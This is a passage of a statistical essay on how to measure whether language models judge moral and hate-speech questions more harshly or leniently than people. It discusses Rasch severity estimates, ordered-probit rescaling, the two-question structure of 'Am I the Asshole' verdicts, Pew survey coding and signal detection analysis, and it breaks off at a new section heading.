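Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this kind of analysis to language models in *Rating the Raters*. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, including how positive or negative it is, how respectful it is, whether it insults, humiliates or dehumanizes a group, and whether it calls for violence or mass killing. The question of whether the comment is hate speech had three possible answers, and the other nine questions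 had five. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine language models for 5,990 of the comments.

They analyzed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Like Bock's model it compares labels in pairs, but only adjacent ones:

log [P(answer *k*) / P(answer *k* − 1)] = *θₙ* − *δᵢ* − *αⱼ* − *τₖ*

Here *θₙ* is the hatefulness of comment *n*, *αⱼ* is the severity of rater *j*, and *τₖ* is the threshold between two adjacent answers. The difficulty *δᵢ* is high for a question like the one on mass killing, which gets a "yes" only for extreme comments. Higher answers always mean more hatefulness. The model separates a comment's hatefulness from a rater's tendency to find everything hateful, while an average of the raw answers would mix the two.

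Contrary to the usual sense of the word, a rater with high severity here lets more comments pass, because they set a higher bar for calling a comment hateful. All nine language models had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

The table gives the estimates and each model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers, relative to GPT-5.4's odds and assuming the thresholds are equal.

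| Language model | Severity | Odds relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.0 |

These figures come from 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from people's ratings, so the severities are on a human scale. In a larger group of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher severity (a correlation of 0.52), meaning they flagged comments less readily.

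The language models were harsher than people on average but not on every question, and a single severity per model hides those differences. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models flagged comments more readily than expected when asked outright whether a comment is hate speech. They generally flagged less readily than expected on questions about dehumanization, violence and mass killing. For example, one comment told an immigrant, in profane language, to learn the local language, and about 65 percent of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22 percent of the models. Every model also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

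Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the language models' answers alone. It ranked the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Before computing this figure, they merged answer options in the way that had worked for human raters, which left only two options each for dehumanization, violence and mass killing.

With all five answers kept, the thresholds for those three questions followed no general order. When thresholds are well ordered, the point where "strongly agree" overtakes "agree", for instance, is higher than the point where "agree" overtakes the neutral answer. The questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking had well-ordered thresholds, and those on insults and status had one step out of place.

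The language models nevertheless agreed with one another about violence more than people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 compared with 0.697. Raters who all switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point agree closely, even though they rarely use the answers in between. The models agreed less about mass killing, with an alpha of 0.547. People's thresholds for that question had also been faulty, which is why the corpus developers had reduced it to two answers, so part of the problem may be the question rather than the models.

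### Disordered thresholds and disordered labels

Psychometricians disagree considerably about whether disordered thresholds contradict the intended order of the answers, as Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) describe in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*.

The thresholds in a Rasch model mark where two adjacent answers are equally likely. *Category, Step and Threshold* contrasts them with Thurstone thresholds, where a judge is as likely to answer at or above a label as below it. Thurstone thresholds can't get out of order, because "acceptable or better" always includes "good". Ordered probit uses Thurstone thresholds.

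*Ordered categories disordered thresholds* (2014) gives an example with five answers, first with thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and then with the middle two swapped, giving −3, 1, −1 and 3. For a case at the center of the scale, the Rasch formula gives the middle answer a probability of 56 percent with the first set and 15 percent with the second, where each neighboring answer gets about 41 percent. The middle answer becomes rare but keeps its place in the order, because each higher answer still becomes more likely relative to each lower one as the latent position rises.

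Bock's formula becomes the Rasch form if we set the slopes *aₖ* to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the intercepts *cₖ* to −(*τ*₁ + … + *τₖ*). The Rasch form therefore fixes the order of the slopes in advance, and swapped thresholds change only how popular the labels are.

Two demonstrations support this reading by showing that either the thresholds or the labels can be disordered while the other stays in order. Both use records in which staff graded how independently patients functioned, on a scale of seven levels. *Disordered rating or partial credit structures (Categories or Rasch-Andrich thresholds)* removes some of the records at level 2, which disorders the thresholds without changing what the levels mean. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* swaps the numbers of levels 1 and 2, as a clerk might by mistake. The thresholds still rise,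 from −2.08 to 2.86, but the mistake shows up in average ability, which is higher for patients coded 1 (−1.97) than for patients coded 2 (−2.18). Linacre (1991), in *Step Disordering and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, concluded that disordered steps don't matter if the scale makes conceptual sense.

Defenders of the test reply that thresholds are supposed to be boundaries, so a later one can't come before an earlier one in a working scale. *Thresholds, Steps and Rating Scale Conceptualization* adds that threshold estimates don't depend on which people are measured, whereas the average ability at each level does. A fault in the thresholds therefore suggests a problem with the instrument. *The validity of polytomous items in the Rasch model* argues that general tests of fit can miss a malfunctioning response scale that the thresholds reveal.

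Both sides can accept that a five-answer question about violence is flawed if raters hardly use the middle answers. But it doesn't follow from the thresholds alone that the answers are in the wrong order. Because the order of moral labels is in doubt, a researcher would learn more from estimating the slopes in Bock's model.

### The assumed shape of the latent scale

The main objection to estimating latent means is that they depend on an assumed distribution. Researchers often defend averages by showing that ordered probit gives similar results. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, examined how sensitive empirical findings are to recodings that preserve the order of the categories. In the working-paper version, they argue that agreement between methods can create an illusion of robustness, because a recoding may still reverse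 the conclusion.

Bond and Lang direct the objection at ordered probit itself. They imagine two groups who report their happiness:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Latent mean, assuming a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% | −0.18 |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% | −0.14 |

Groups A and B give the same answers about their happiness, except that 5 percent of group A answer "very happy" where the same share of group B answer "pretty happy". An ordered probit model still estimates that group A is less happy on average. It fits the larger share at the top with a wider bell curve. Because more than half of each group choose the lowest answer, the wider curve also extends further down, which lowers the average by more than the extra "very happy" answers raise it. By the same logic, a language model that upgraded some of its "acceptable" verdicts to "good"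 could be scored as harsher.

The earlier inversion depends on the same kind of inference. The model with a latent mean of −0.5 counts as harsher than people only because the bell curve supplies extreme condemnation that no verdict records. An ordinal scale allows us to replace each degree of approval *u* with *e*^(*cu*), where *c* is positive. This stretches the approving end and moves the thresholds along with it, so every verdict stays the same. The new mean is

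*e*^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

With *c* = 1, the average is *e*^0.5 = 1.65 for people and *e*^1.5 = 4.48 for the model, so the model is now more lenient. Any *c* above 1/3 has this effect. At *c* = 1/3 the distributions are only mildly lopsided, with the average at the 57th percentile for people and the 63rd for the model. For comparison, Bond and Lang note that average income in the United States is at the 74th percentile.

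In the running example, ordered probit gave the model 0.60 and people 0.50. Stretching the disapproving end instead reverses this result, even with *c* as low as 0.10. At that value, the model's average sits at about the 47th percentile of its own distribution rather than the 50th. The model's apparent leniency therefore depends on the curve being almost perfectly symmetrical.

Bond and Lang show that whenever two normal distributions differ in spread, some order-preserving rescaling reverses the order of their means. In their view, the standard methods avoid this problem only if the spreads are exactly equal, and no finite sample can establish that.

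Switching to latent medians helps only in part. Their order stays the same under any such stretch, but if people's median and the model's fall under the same label, as they do in both examples, the data don't show which is higher, and the assumed curve again determines the answer.

Other economists reply that a reversal can be possible but implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reanalyzed American happiness data in which the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as national income rose. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness falls slightly. It rises only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and no recoding makes that rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang found significant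 reversals, mainly because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call a reversal highly speculative if it depends on this unobserved variation and recoding the answers alone can't produce it.

They also cite evidence that people use response scales in a roughly linear way. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this in an experiment on wellbeing questions and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then re-estimated results from 72 economics papers on wellbeing. Recodings that preserve the order of the answers could reverse the sign of about 60 percent of the results, but recodings as mild as their experiment suggested could reverse only about 20 percent. Comparisons of effect size were much more sensitive to recoding, and plausible recodings could change the estimated tradeoff between income and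 unemployment tenfold.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for moral verdicts. Kaiser and Vendrik note that departures from equal steps seem larger when a scale has as few as three answers, the number Pew's question offers. Everyone also ranks the answers to wellbeing questions in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show where people would place "not a moral issue".

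## Whether moral verdicts lie on a single line

Averaging and ordered probit both assume that the verdict labels fall on a single line from harsh to mild. Better estimates of the spacing between labels can't test this assumption, because labels that answer two separate questions may not belong on one line.

### Who is at fault

*Scruples* (2020), a collection of 32,000 forum posts with more than 600,000 judgments, renames the forum's five verdicts "author", "other", "everybody", "nobody" and "info". The first four identify who did wrong and have no obvious order from harsh to lenient.

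Let *a* be 1 if a verdict puts the narrator at fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let *o* be the same for the other party. The four verdicts are the four combinations of *a* and *o*, which form a square. The percentages are made up, and those for people come before those for a language model.

| | Other party not at fault (*o* = 0) | Other party at fault (*o* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator not at fault (*a* = 0) | NAH (20%, 20%) | NTA (45%, 40%) |
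| Narrator at fault (*a* = 1) | YTA (25%, 15%) | ESH (10%, 25%) |

People blame the narrator in 25 + 10 = 35 percent of verdicts, and the model does so in 15 + 25 = 40 percent. People blame the other party in 45 + 10 = 55 percent of verdicts, and the model does so in 40 + 25 = 65 percent. Whether the model is harsher than people depends on how we combine these figures.

| What we measure | Formula | People | Model | The model looks |
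|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame on the narrator | *a* | 0.35 | 0.40 | harsher |
| Blame on the narrator minus blame on the other party | *a* − *o* | −0.20 | −0.25 | more lenient |
| Total blame | *a* + *o* | 0.90 | 1.05 | harsher |
| A line with NTA 0, NAH 1, ESH 2, YTA 3 | 1 + 2*a* − *o* | 1.15 | 1.15 | the same |

The model blames narrators more often than people do, and the gap is even larger for the other party. On average, a narrator who asks whether they did wrong would therefore get a harsher answer from the model than from people, but one who asks whether they or their ex behaved worse would get a kinder answer.

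The last row uses the coding from the first section. At the corners of the square, the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 for NTA, 1 for NAH, 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 for ESH and 1 + 2 = 3 for YTA, matching that coding. A researcher who numbers the verdicts from 0 to 3 in this order therefore counts the narrator's fault twice and subtracts the other party's.

The verdicts stay in the order NTA, NAH, ESH, YTA whenever the narrator's fault counts more than the other party's, not only when it counts twice as much. If it counts *w* times as much, the model's mean minus the human mean is 0.05*w* − 0.10, so the model is more lenient than people if *w* is below 2 and harsher if *w* is above 2. Two researchers who agree on the order can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model.

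### How studies flatten the square

The 0-to-3 scale is only a possible coding, but *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) puts the verdicts in the same order without numbering them. It describes a system that answers four yes-or-no questions about the narrator: whether they caused unjustified harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologized. If they caused no such harm, the verdict is NTA. If the harm was unintended, the verdict is NAH when the narrator showed empathy or apologized and ESH when they did neither. If the harm was intended, the verdict is YTA.

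These verdicts form a line from innocence to malice only because the system ignores what the other party did. If the narrator accidentally dented a neighbor's car and refused to apologize, the system would return "Everyone Sucks Here", although the neighbor did nothing wrong.

Other studies keep the forum's meanings and measure only *a*, narrator blame. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) merges YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH because the merged labels "convey the same judgment towards the protagonist". *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) merges them the same way for 126,716 comments. Annotators agree more often on narrator blame than on the five separate labels.

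*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) groups the verdicts differently. It instructs a language model to sort replies to narrators, putting NAH and ESH in one group with replies such as "both sides" and "depends", and keeping YTA and NTA separate. A researcher who then placed the combined group halfway between YTA and NTA would be measuring *a* − *o*, so the verdict that nobody did wrong would get the same score as the verdict that everybody did.

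Offering only YTA and NTA creates another problem, because these verdicts are at opposite corners of the square, so switching between them changes the answers to both questions. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 forum posts in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other party's gender (man or woman). Four language models then judged every version. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of a YTA verdict by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the model, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

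The verdict therefore depended more on the gender of the other party, whom the forum's question doesn't mention, than on the narrator's. But two labels can't show whether the models started blaming the narrator, stopped blaming the other party, or both. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the cost. GPT-5 mini answered NTA when the partner was a man. When the partner was a woman, it answered YTA, but its explanation began "You're both at fault". The matching label in the forum's full list is ESH, which would have shown that the model blamed the girlfriend too.

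Even four labels leave out degrees of fault. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) includes instructions for rating how certain commenters are, which mention some who choose ESH but blame one person more, and others who choose YTA but think the other person also deserves some blame. If *a* and *o* can take values between 0 and 1, such verdicts fall inside the square or along its edges, but we still need two numbers to describe them.

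The choice of line matters less when judges rarely use NAH and ESH. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, the forum's final verdicts from November 2022 to early April 2023 were 72 percent NTA, 16 percent YTA, 5 percent NAH and 4 percent ESH. In *Scruples*, NAH and ESH together make up 13.7 percent. If every verdict were NTA or YTA, *o* would always equal 1 − *a*. A coding that adds *p* points for the narrator's fault and subtracts *q* points for the other party's would then give

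*pa* − *q*(1 − *a*) = (*p* + *q*)*a* − *q*

This rises with narrator blame whenever *p* + *q* is positive, so every such coding shows bias in the same direction. The made-up model differs from people mostly in how often it uses ESH, which is why the measures give different results for it.

### INFO as a non-answer

INFO, the request for more information, has no place on the square because it answers neither question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted neutral advice as INFO, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* groups replies that only ask for information with refusals. Requests for information, neutral advice and refusals differ from one another, but none of them is a moderately harsh verdict.

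A researcher might still put INFO at the center of the square, with *a* and *o* both equal to 0.5. On the line from 0 to 3 this gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, halfway between NAH and ESH. That would be a reasonable estimate of the eventual verdict's score if the researcher had reason to think that each party would turn out to be at fault half the time. But INFO means "I can't tell yet", and a score of 1.5 misdescribes it as a judgment that each party is half at fault.

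Leaving INFO out avoids inventing a verdict, but it can make a model look harsher or more lenient than people when it isn't. Suppose people blame the narrator in 38 of 100 cases. A model answers INFO in 10 of those cases and blames the narrator in 36 of the other 90. That is 40 percent of its verdicts, so it looks harsher than people. If it had given a verdict in every case, it could have blamed the narrator in anywhere from 36 to 46 of the 100, so we don't know whether the model or people are harsher.

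On the forum this range would usually be narrow, because only about 2 percent of final verdicts are INFO. It could be much wider for a chatbot that often responds to moral questions with advice or more questions. A researcher can report the INFO share and the range alongside the narrator blame.

### "Not a moral issue" as a midpoint

Pew's three answers also combine two questions. The first is whether the conduct is a moral issue. The second is whether it is acceptable, which arises only for people who consider it a moral issue. "Not a moral issue" answers only the first question, so placing it between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" is the researcher's decision.

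Researchers usually code the answer as 0 (halfway between +1 and −1), leave it out, or merge it with "acceptable", as Pew Research Center does in its summaries. The country figures below come from Pew's 2025 survey, released in March 2026. In the "left out" column, only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers count. In the columns on either side, the few remaining answers count as 0.

| Conduct and country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Score with "not a moral issue" at 0 | Score with it left out | Score with it merged |
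|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, Germany | 31% | 25% | 42% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Marijuana, Netherlands | 45% | 32% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Divorce, South Korea | 41% | 12% | 45% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Divorce, Brazil | 57% | 21% | 19% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The Dutch look more lenient than the Germans about marijuana if we code "not a moral issue" as 0, the midpoint, or leave it out, but less lenient if we merge it with "acceptable". Brazil looks more lenient than South Korea about divorce only if we code "not a moral issue" as 0.

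If we score "not a moral issue" as *m*, the marijuana score is 0.06 + 0.42*m* for Germany and 0.13 + 0.20*m* for the Netherlands. The two scores are equal at *m* = 0.32, about two thirds of the way from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". Germany's score is higher only if *m* is above that point, so a researcher comparing the two countries needs to know on which side "not a moral issue" belongs.

Each country had only about 1,000 respondents, so the differences of 0.07 in the midpoint column are only about twice their standard errors, even before allowing for the survey's design. The United States provides a larger reversal. There, 24 percent called marijuana acceptable, 23 percent wrong and 52 percent not a moral issue. With the midpoint coding, the American score is 0.01, well below the Dutch 0.13. With the merged coding it is 0.53, well above the Dutch 0.33. (The American wording, "morally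 wrong", may account for part of the difference.)

Pew Research Center describes Americans as among the most accepting of marijuana use because only 23 percent call it wrong. The United States ranks second of the 25 countries by that measure, behind Canada. It falls to fifth if we code "not a moral issue" as 0, and to eighth if we rank countries by the share who call marijuana use morally acceptable.

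The same choice affects how we describe changes over time. Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?* gives results from the 2013 survey that Ramezani and Xu used. In France, 12 percent of respondents called extramarital affairs acceptable, 47 percent called them unacceptable and about 40 percent said they were not a moral issue. In 2025 the figures were 17, 53 and 27 percent. The midpoint score barely moved, from −0.35 to −0.36. The French seem to have become harsher if we use the merged score, which fell from 0.05 to −0.09, but more lenient if we leave out "not a moral issue", because the score then rises from −0.59 to −0.51.

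Merging is the easiest of the three options to defend when the researcher is asking how many people condemn the conduct, because someone who thinks drinking isn't a moral issue presumably doesn't think it's morally unacceptable. Merging is harder to justify when the question is how many people approve, because a person can think gambling is foolish but not a moral issue.

Some respondents volunteered that their judgment depended on the situation. In Israel, 26 percent gave this answer about abortion, compared with 14 percent who called abortion acceptable and 16 percent who said it was not a moral issue. People who say it depends presumably condemn some abortions, unlike people who say abortion isn't a moral issue. Mohammadi and colleagues coded both answers as 0, which hides that difference.

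On the midpoint coding, Israel's score for abortion is −0.26. The score would be 0 if everyone who said "it depends" had chosen "acceptable", and −0.52 if they had all chosen "unacceptable". The data for the United States and Australia don't include "it depends" as an answer, so we can't tell which labels people with that view chose there.

### Good, acceptable and wrong

Shaw and colleagues used the labels "good", "acceptable" and "wrong", which look more like a scale but mix two kinds of judgment that philosophers distinguish. "Good" is a judgment of value, while "acceptable" and "wrong" are judgments of duty, which concern whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden.

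The distinction matters most for supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. As Horgan and Timmons (2010) recount, the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued in 1958 that the usual division of acts into obligatory, morally indifferent and wrong left them out. One of his examples was a person who falls on a grenade to save others, which is admirable but not a duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) sets out a scheme for evaluating both doing an act and not doing it. The table adapts this scheme and adds examples.

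| Doing it | Not doing it | Kind of act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | Required | Repaying a debt |
| Good | Not bad | Beyond duty | Falling on a grenade to save others |
| Neither | Neither | Indifferent | Taking the stairs instead of the elevator |
| Bad | Not good | Bad but permitted | Lingering at a restaurant table while others wait |
| Bad | Good | Forbidden | Theft |

Some of these acts fit more than one of the three labels, "good", "acceptable" and "wrong". Repaying a debt is good, but a judge might call it "acceptable" because everyone should do it. If a language model reserved "good" for acts beyond duty and people didn't, the model would give more "acceptable" verdicts than people without judging the acts more harshly. Lingering at the table could be "acceptable" because no rule forbids it, or "wrong" because it is inconsiderate.

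"Acceptable" also covers acts of different moral weight. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can get in touch with someone by visiting, calling or emailing. All three are permissible and none is morally indifferent, but the person may do only the minimum or go beyond it.

For serious misconduct, "wrong" belongs at the bottom of the list. The entry on supererogation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that examples of bad but permitted acts tend to be trivial, because a moral system doesn't normally permit seriously bad conduct. The order of "good" and "acceptable" is less certain, since it depends on whether the judge is thinking about value or duty.

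Even the firmer boundary, between acceptable and wrong, doesn't always match how much good an act does. Suppose you can enter a collapsing building and save either one person or two, and either rescue would crush both your arms. Staying outside seems permissible because going in would injure you so badly. Saving only one person seems wrong because you could have saved both with no further injury. Yet saving one person does more good than saving nobody. A judge who labeled staying outside "acceptable" and saving only one "wrong" would be ranking the acts by duty, and a researcher who read those labels as measures of how much good each act does would get the order backward.

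### Wrongness and blame

In psychology, Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, draws a related distinction among four ways people judge misconduct: evaluations ("that was bad"), norm judgments ("that isn't permitted"), judgments of wrongness and judgments of blame. People typically call an act wrong when someone intentionally breaks a moral norm. They may also blame someone for an accident, and their blame depends on whether that person had a good reason, could have prevented the outcome and had a duty to do so.

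Pew's respondents make norm judgments about kinds of conduct. The Norm Bank's label "wrong" records a judgment of wrongness, and the forum's verdicts assign blame to particular people. Suppose a host forgets a guest's nut allergy and the guest falls ill. The host didn't intend any harm, so "wrong" fits poorly, but many people would blame the host for not checking. A judge could consistently choose YTA on the forum's list and avoid "wrong" on the Norm Bank's. If a researcher combined the two datasets on one scale, the same opinion would count as harsh in one and lenient in the other.

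Some of these judgments come in degrees more readily than others. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found that "bad" occurs 216 times as often in phrases that express degree, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", as in categorical ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. People seem to treat permission mostly as a yes-or-no matter, which makes an average of several grades of permission harder to interpret.

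"Wrong" is also not simply the opposite of "permissible". Malle describes an experiment on diverting a runaway trolley, which would save several people but let one die. Of the participants asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65 percent said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of a separate group should have called it wrong, but 49 percent did. Before judging, though, that group learned what the person had decided, so part of the difference may come from judging a completed act.

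Other studies found little or no difference. Malle cites experiments in which ratings of "wrong", "blameworthy" and "impermissible" were similar, and suggests that rating scales and descriptions of completed acts may have led participants to treat the questions as the same. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* also found no significant difference between final judgments of wrongness and blame, although participants' mouse movements as they answered differed slightly under some conditions. Each participant in that study answered both kinds of question, which may have blurred the distinction.

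The evidence for separate judgments is stronger when a person's intention does not match the outcome. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude that judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character give different weights to what a person was thinking and to what happened. Treating "wrong" and "to blame" as the same verdict may do little harm when the case is an intentional theft, but it is riskier with accidents and failed attempts.

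### Labels that form a line

Some sets of labels can still lie on a single line because researchers designed them as grades, as Zhang and colleagues did with their five levels. They also sorted acts by the type of moral concern involved. They used the median and an ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha for the grades, but the majority answer and the nominal version for the types of concern, which have no order.

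In *Value Entanglement* (2026), language models rate actions from −10, "very morally wrong", to 10, "very morally virtuous". These labels make clear that lower numbers are harsher verdicts. The same prompts ask for ratings of grammar from −10 to 10, where 10 means "perfectly grammatical". A sentence gets a 10 if it has no errors, but an action must do more than avoid wrongdoing to be very virtuous. The model must therefore grade both misconduct and merit on the same moral scale.

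Those two halves of the scale may not mirror each other. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, found that people distinguish more finely between having a thought, wanting to act on it and intending to do so when they assign blame than when they give praise. They found weaker evidence that people blame bad behavior more strongly than they praise good behavior. A scale from −10 to 10 can still have a clear order, but a step of one point may mean something different on each side of zero.

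Labels that answer two questions can also have an order. Malle describes experiments that vary whether a person had a bad intention and whether the outcome was bad. The four combinations form a two-by-two grid like the forum's, yet people consistently rank them from mildest to harshest: no violation, accident, failed attempt, intentional violation. A bad intention and a bad outcome both count against the same person, and people give more weight to the intention. On the forum, the other party's fault might count in the narrator's favor, count against everyone involved, or not matter.

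Stating one question removes that ambiguity. Each question below puts the forum's verdicts in order, though with ties.

| Question | Verdicts from mildest to harshest |
|---|---|
| Does the verdict blame the narrator? | NTA and NAH, then ESH and YTA |
| Does it blame the narrator more than the other party? | NTA, then NAH and ESH, then YTA |
| How many of the two parties does it blame? | NAH, then NTA and YTA, then ESH |

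The question also has to specify which act is being judged. The instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* cover narrators who ask whether they would be wrong to do something, such as send an angry email. They rule out NTA for a reply that excuses the narrator's feelings but advises against the email, because the narrator asked about the email. If the question didn't specify the act, one coder could score that reply as lenient and another as harsh.

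None of the three questions produces the full order NTA, NAH, ESH, YTA without ties. A researcher who wants that order could ask raters how harsh each verdict is on the narrator, or fit Bock's nominal response model to see whether one latent scale orders the verdicts that way. Even if the results supported that order, the researcher would still need a value for the weight *w*.

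## What studies of leniency and harshness found, and what each finding rests on

Several studies conclude that language models are more lenient than people, and a few conclude that they are harsher. Many of these studies use only two labels, often after merging a longer list. With two labels, the spacing between them can't change whether models come out as more lenient or harsher than people, but the way researchers merged the labels and the cases they chose still can.

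### Five models and 847 forum posts

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, collected 847 top-rated posts from "Am I the Asshole". They took the forum's official verdict on each post, counted NAH together with NTA, and removed ambiguous or contested cases, presumably including the ESH posts.

Five models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then answered yes or no when asked whether the narrator had acted like an asshole. The table shows their majority verdict for the 813 posts without a tie.

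| | Models blame the narrator | Models clear the narrator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum blames the narrator | 276 | 155 | 431 |
| Forum clears the narrator | 38 | 344 | 382 |
| Total | 314 | 499 | 813 |

The models cleared 36.0 percent of the narrators whom the forum had blamed, and blamed 9.9 percent of those whom it had cleared. Li and colleagues checked this imbalance with McNemar's test, which ignores the 620 agreements and compares the two kinds of disagreement. If both kinds were equally likely, we would expect about 96.5 of each. The test statistic is

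(155 − 38)² / (155 + 38) = 70.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so the imbalance is not a fluke.

The counts for the two kinds of disagreement differ by 117, which is also the difference between the 431 narrators the forum blamed and the 314 the models blamed. McNemar's test therefore shows that the models blamed fewer narrators than the forum did on these posts. It doesn't show that they would blame fewer on other posts, because the result depends on how many narrators the forum blamed.

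The forum blamed 53 percent of the narrators in the table, but it normally blames far fewer. YTA made up about 17 percent of the final YTA, NTA and NAH verdicts from 2022 and 2023 described earlier. If the models kept the same error rates on 1,000 posts with that mix, they would clear 62 of the 172 narrators whom the forum blamed and blame 82 of the 828 whom it cleared. They would blame 192 narrators in total, 20 more than the forum, and so look slightly harsher than people.

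In general, if the forum blames a share *p* of the narrators, the models blame fewer than the forum only when

0.360*p* > 0.099(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above about 22 percent. The error rates might of course be different on ordinary posts, which are less popular and more often contested.

Choosing cases by their verdict can make one panel of people seem more lenient than another, even when the two are equally lenient. Suppose two panels judge the same 1,000 posts. Each panel blames 170 narrators, including 40 whom the other panel clears, so neither is more lenient. A researcher then picks 431 narrators whom the first panel blamed and 382 whom it cleared. On average, the second panel will clear 101 of the 431 (40 in every 170) and blame 18 of the 382 (40 in every 830). McNemar's statistic is then about 58, and the second panel seems much more lenient than the first. This happens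 because the selection raised the share of narrators whom the first panel blamed, including those whom only the first panel blamed.

Li and colleagues reduced this problem by removing contested cases, where two panels are most likely to disagree. A second set of human verdicts on the same posts would show how much of the problem remains.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to blame

A model can clear many narrators whom the forum blamed because it is reluctant to blame anyone, or because it can't tell which narrators people would blame. Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory. Suppose each post gives the model some impression of guilt, and the model blames the narrator when that impression is above a cutoff. Suppose also that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for narrators the forum cleared and one, with a higher average,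 for narrators it blamed.

Let *H* be the share of forum-blamed narrators whom the model also blames, and *F* the share of forum-cleared narrators whom it blames. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The discrimination *d*′ is the distance between the two curves. The criterion *c* is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means reluctance to blame. For the majority verdicts above, *H* is 0.640 and *F* is 0.099, which gives

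*d*′ = 0.36 + 1.28 = 1.64 and *c* = −(0.36 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.46

If the models had discriminated equally well but had no bias toward either verdict (a criterion of zero), they would have made each kind of error about 21 percent of the time. Their actual errors therefore show a reluctance to blame. If we treat every disagreement as the opposite verdict, the criterion for individual models ranges from 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.61 for o4-mini.

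However, zero is not the human criterion. The forum's verdicts define the two groups of narrators, so the data contain no *H* or *F* for people. Nor is zero the most accurate place for the cutoff unless half the narrators are guilty. A judge who wants as few errors as possible should set the criterion at

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d*′

where *p* is again the share of narrators whom the forum blames. With a *d*′ of 1.64, this is −0.07 for the 813 posts and 0.96 for the forum's usual mix. The models were more reluctant to blame than suited the posts they judged, but less reluctant than would suit the forum as a whole. They may have learned from their training data that the forum clears most narrators, and nobody told them that this sample was different.

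Such expectations can move a model's criterion a long way. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a different task, in which models judged whether AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, but not in the other 24, where the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The average shift was 1.19 for the criterion and only 0.14 for *d*′. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a different instruction could make the same model look harsher or more lenient.

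### Missed verdicts in ELEPHANT

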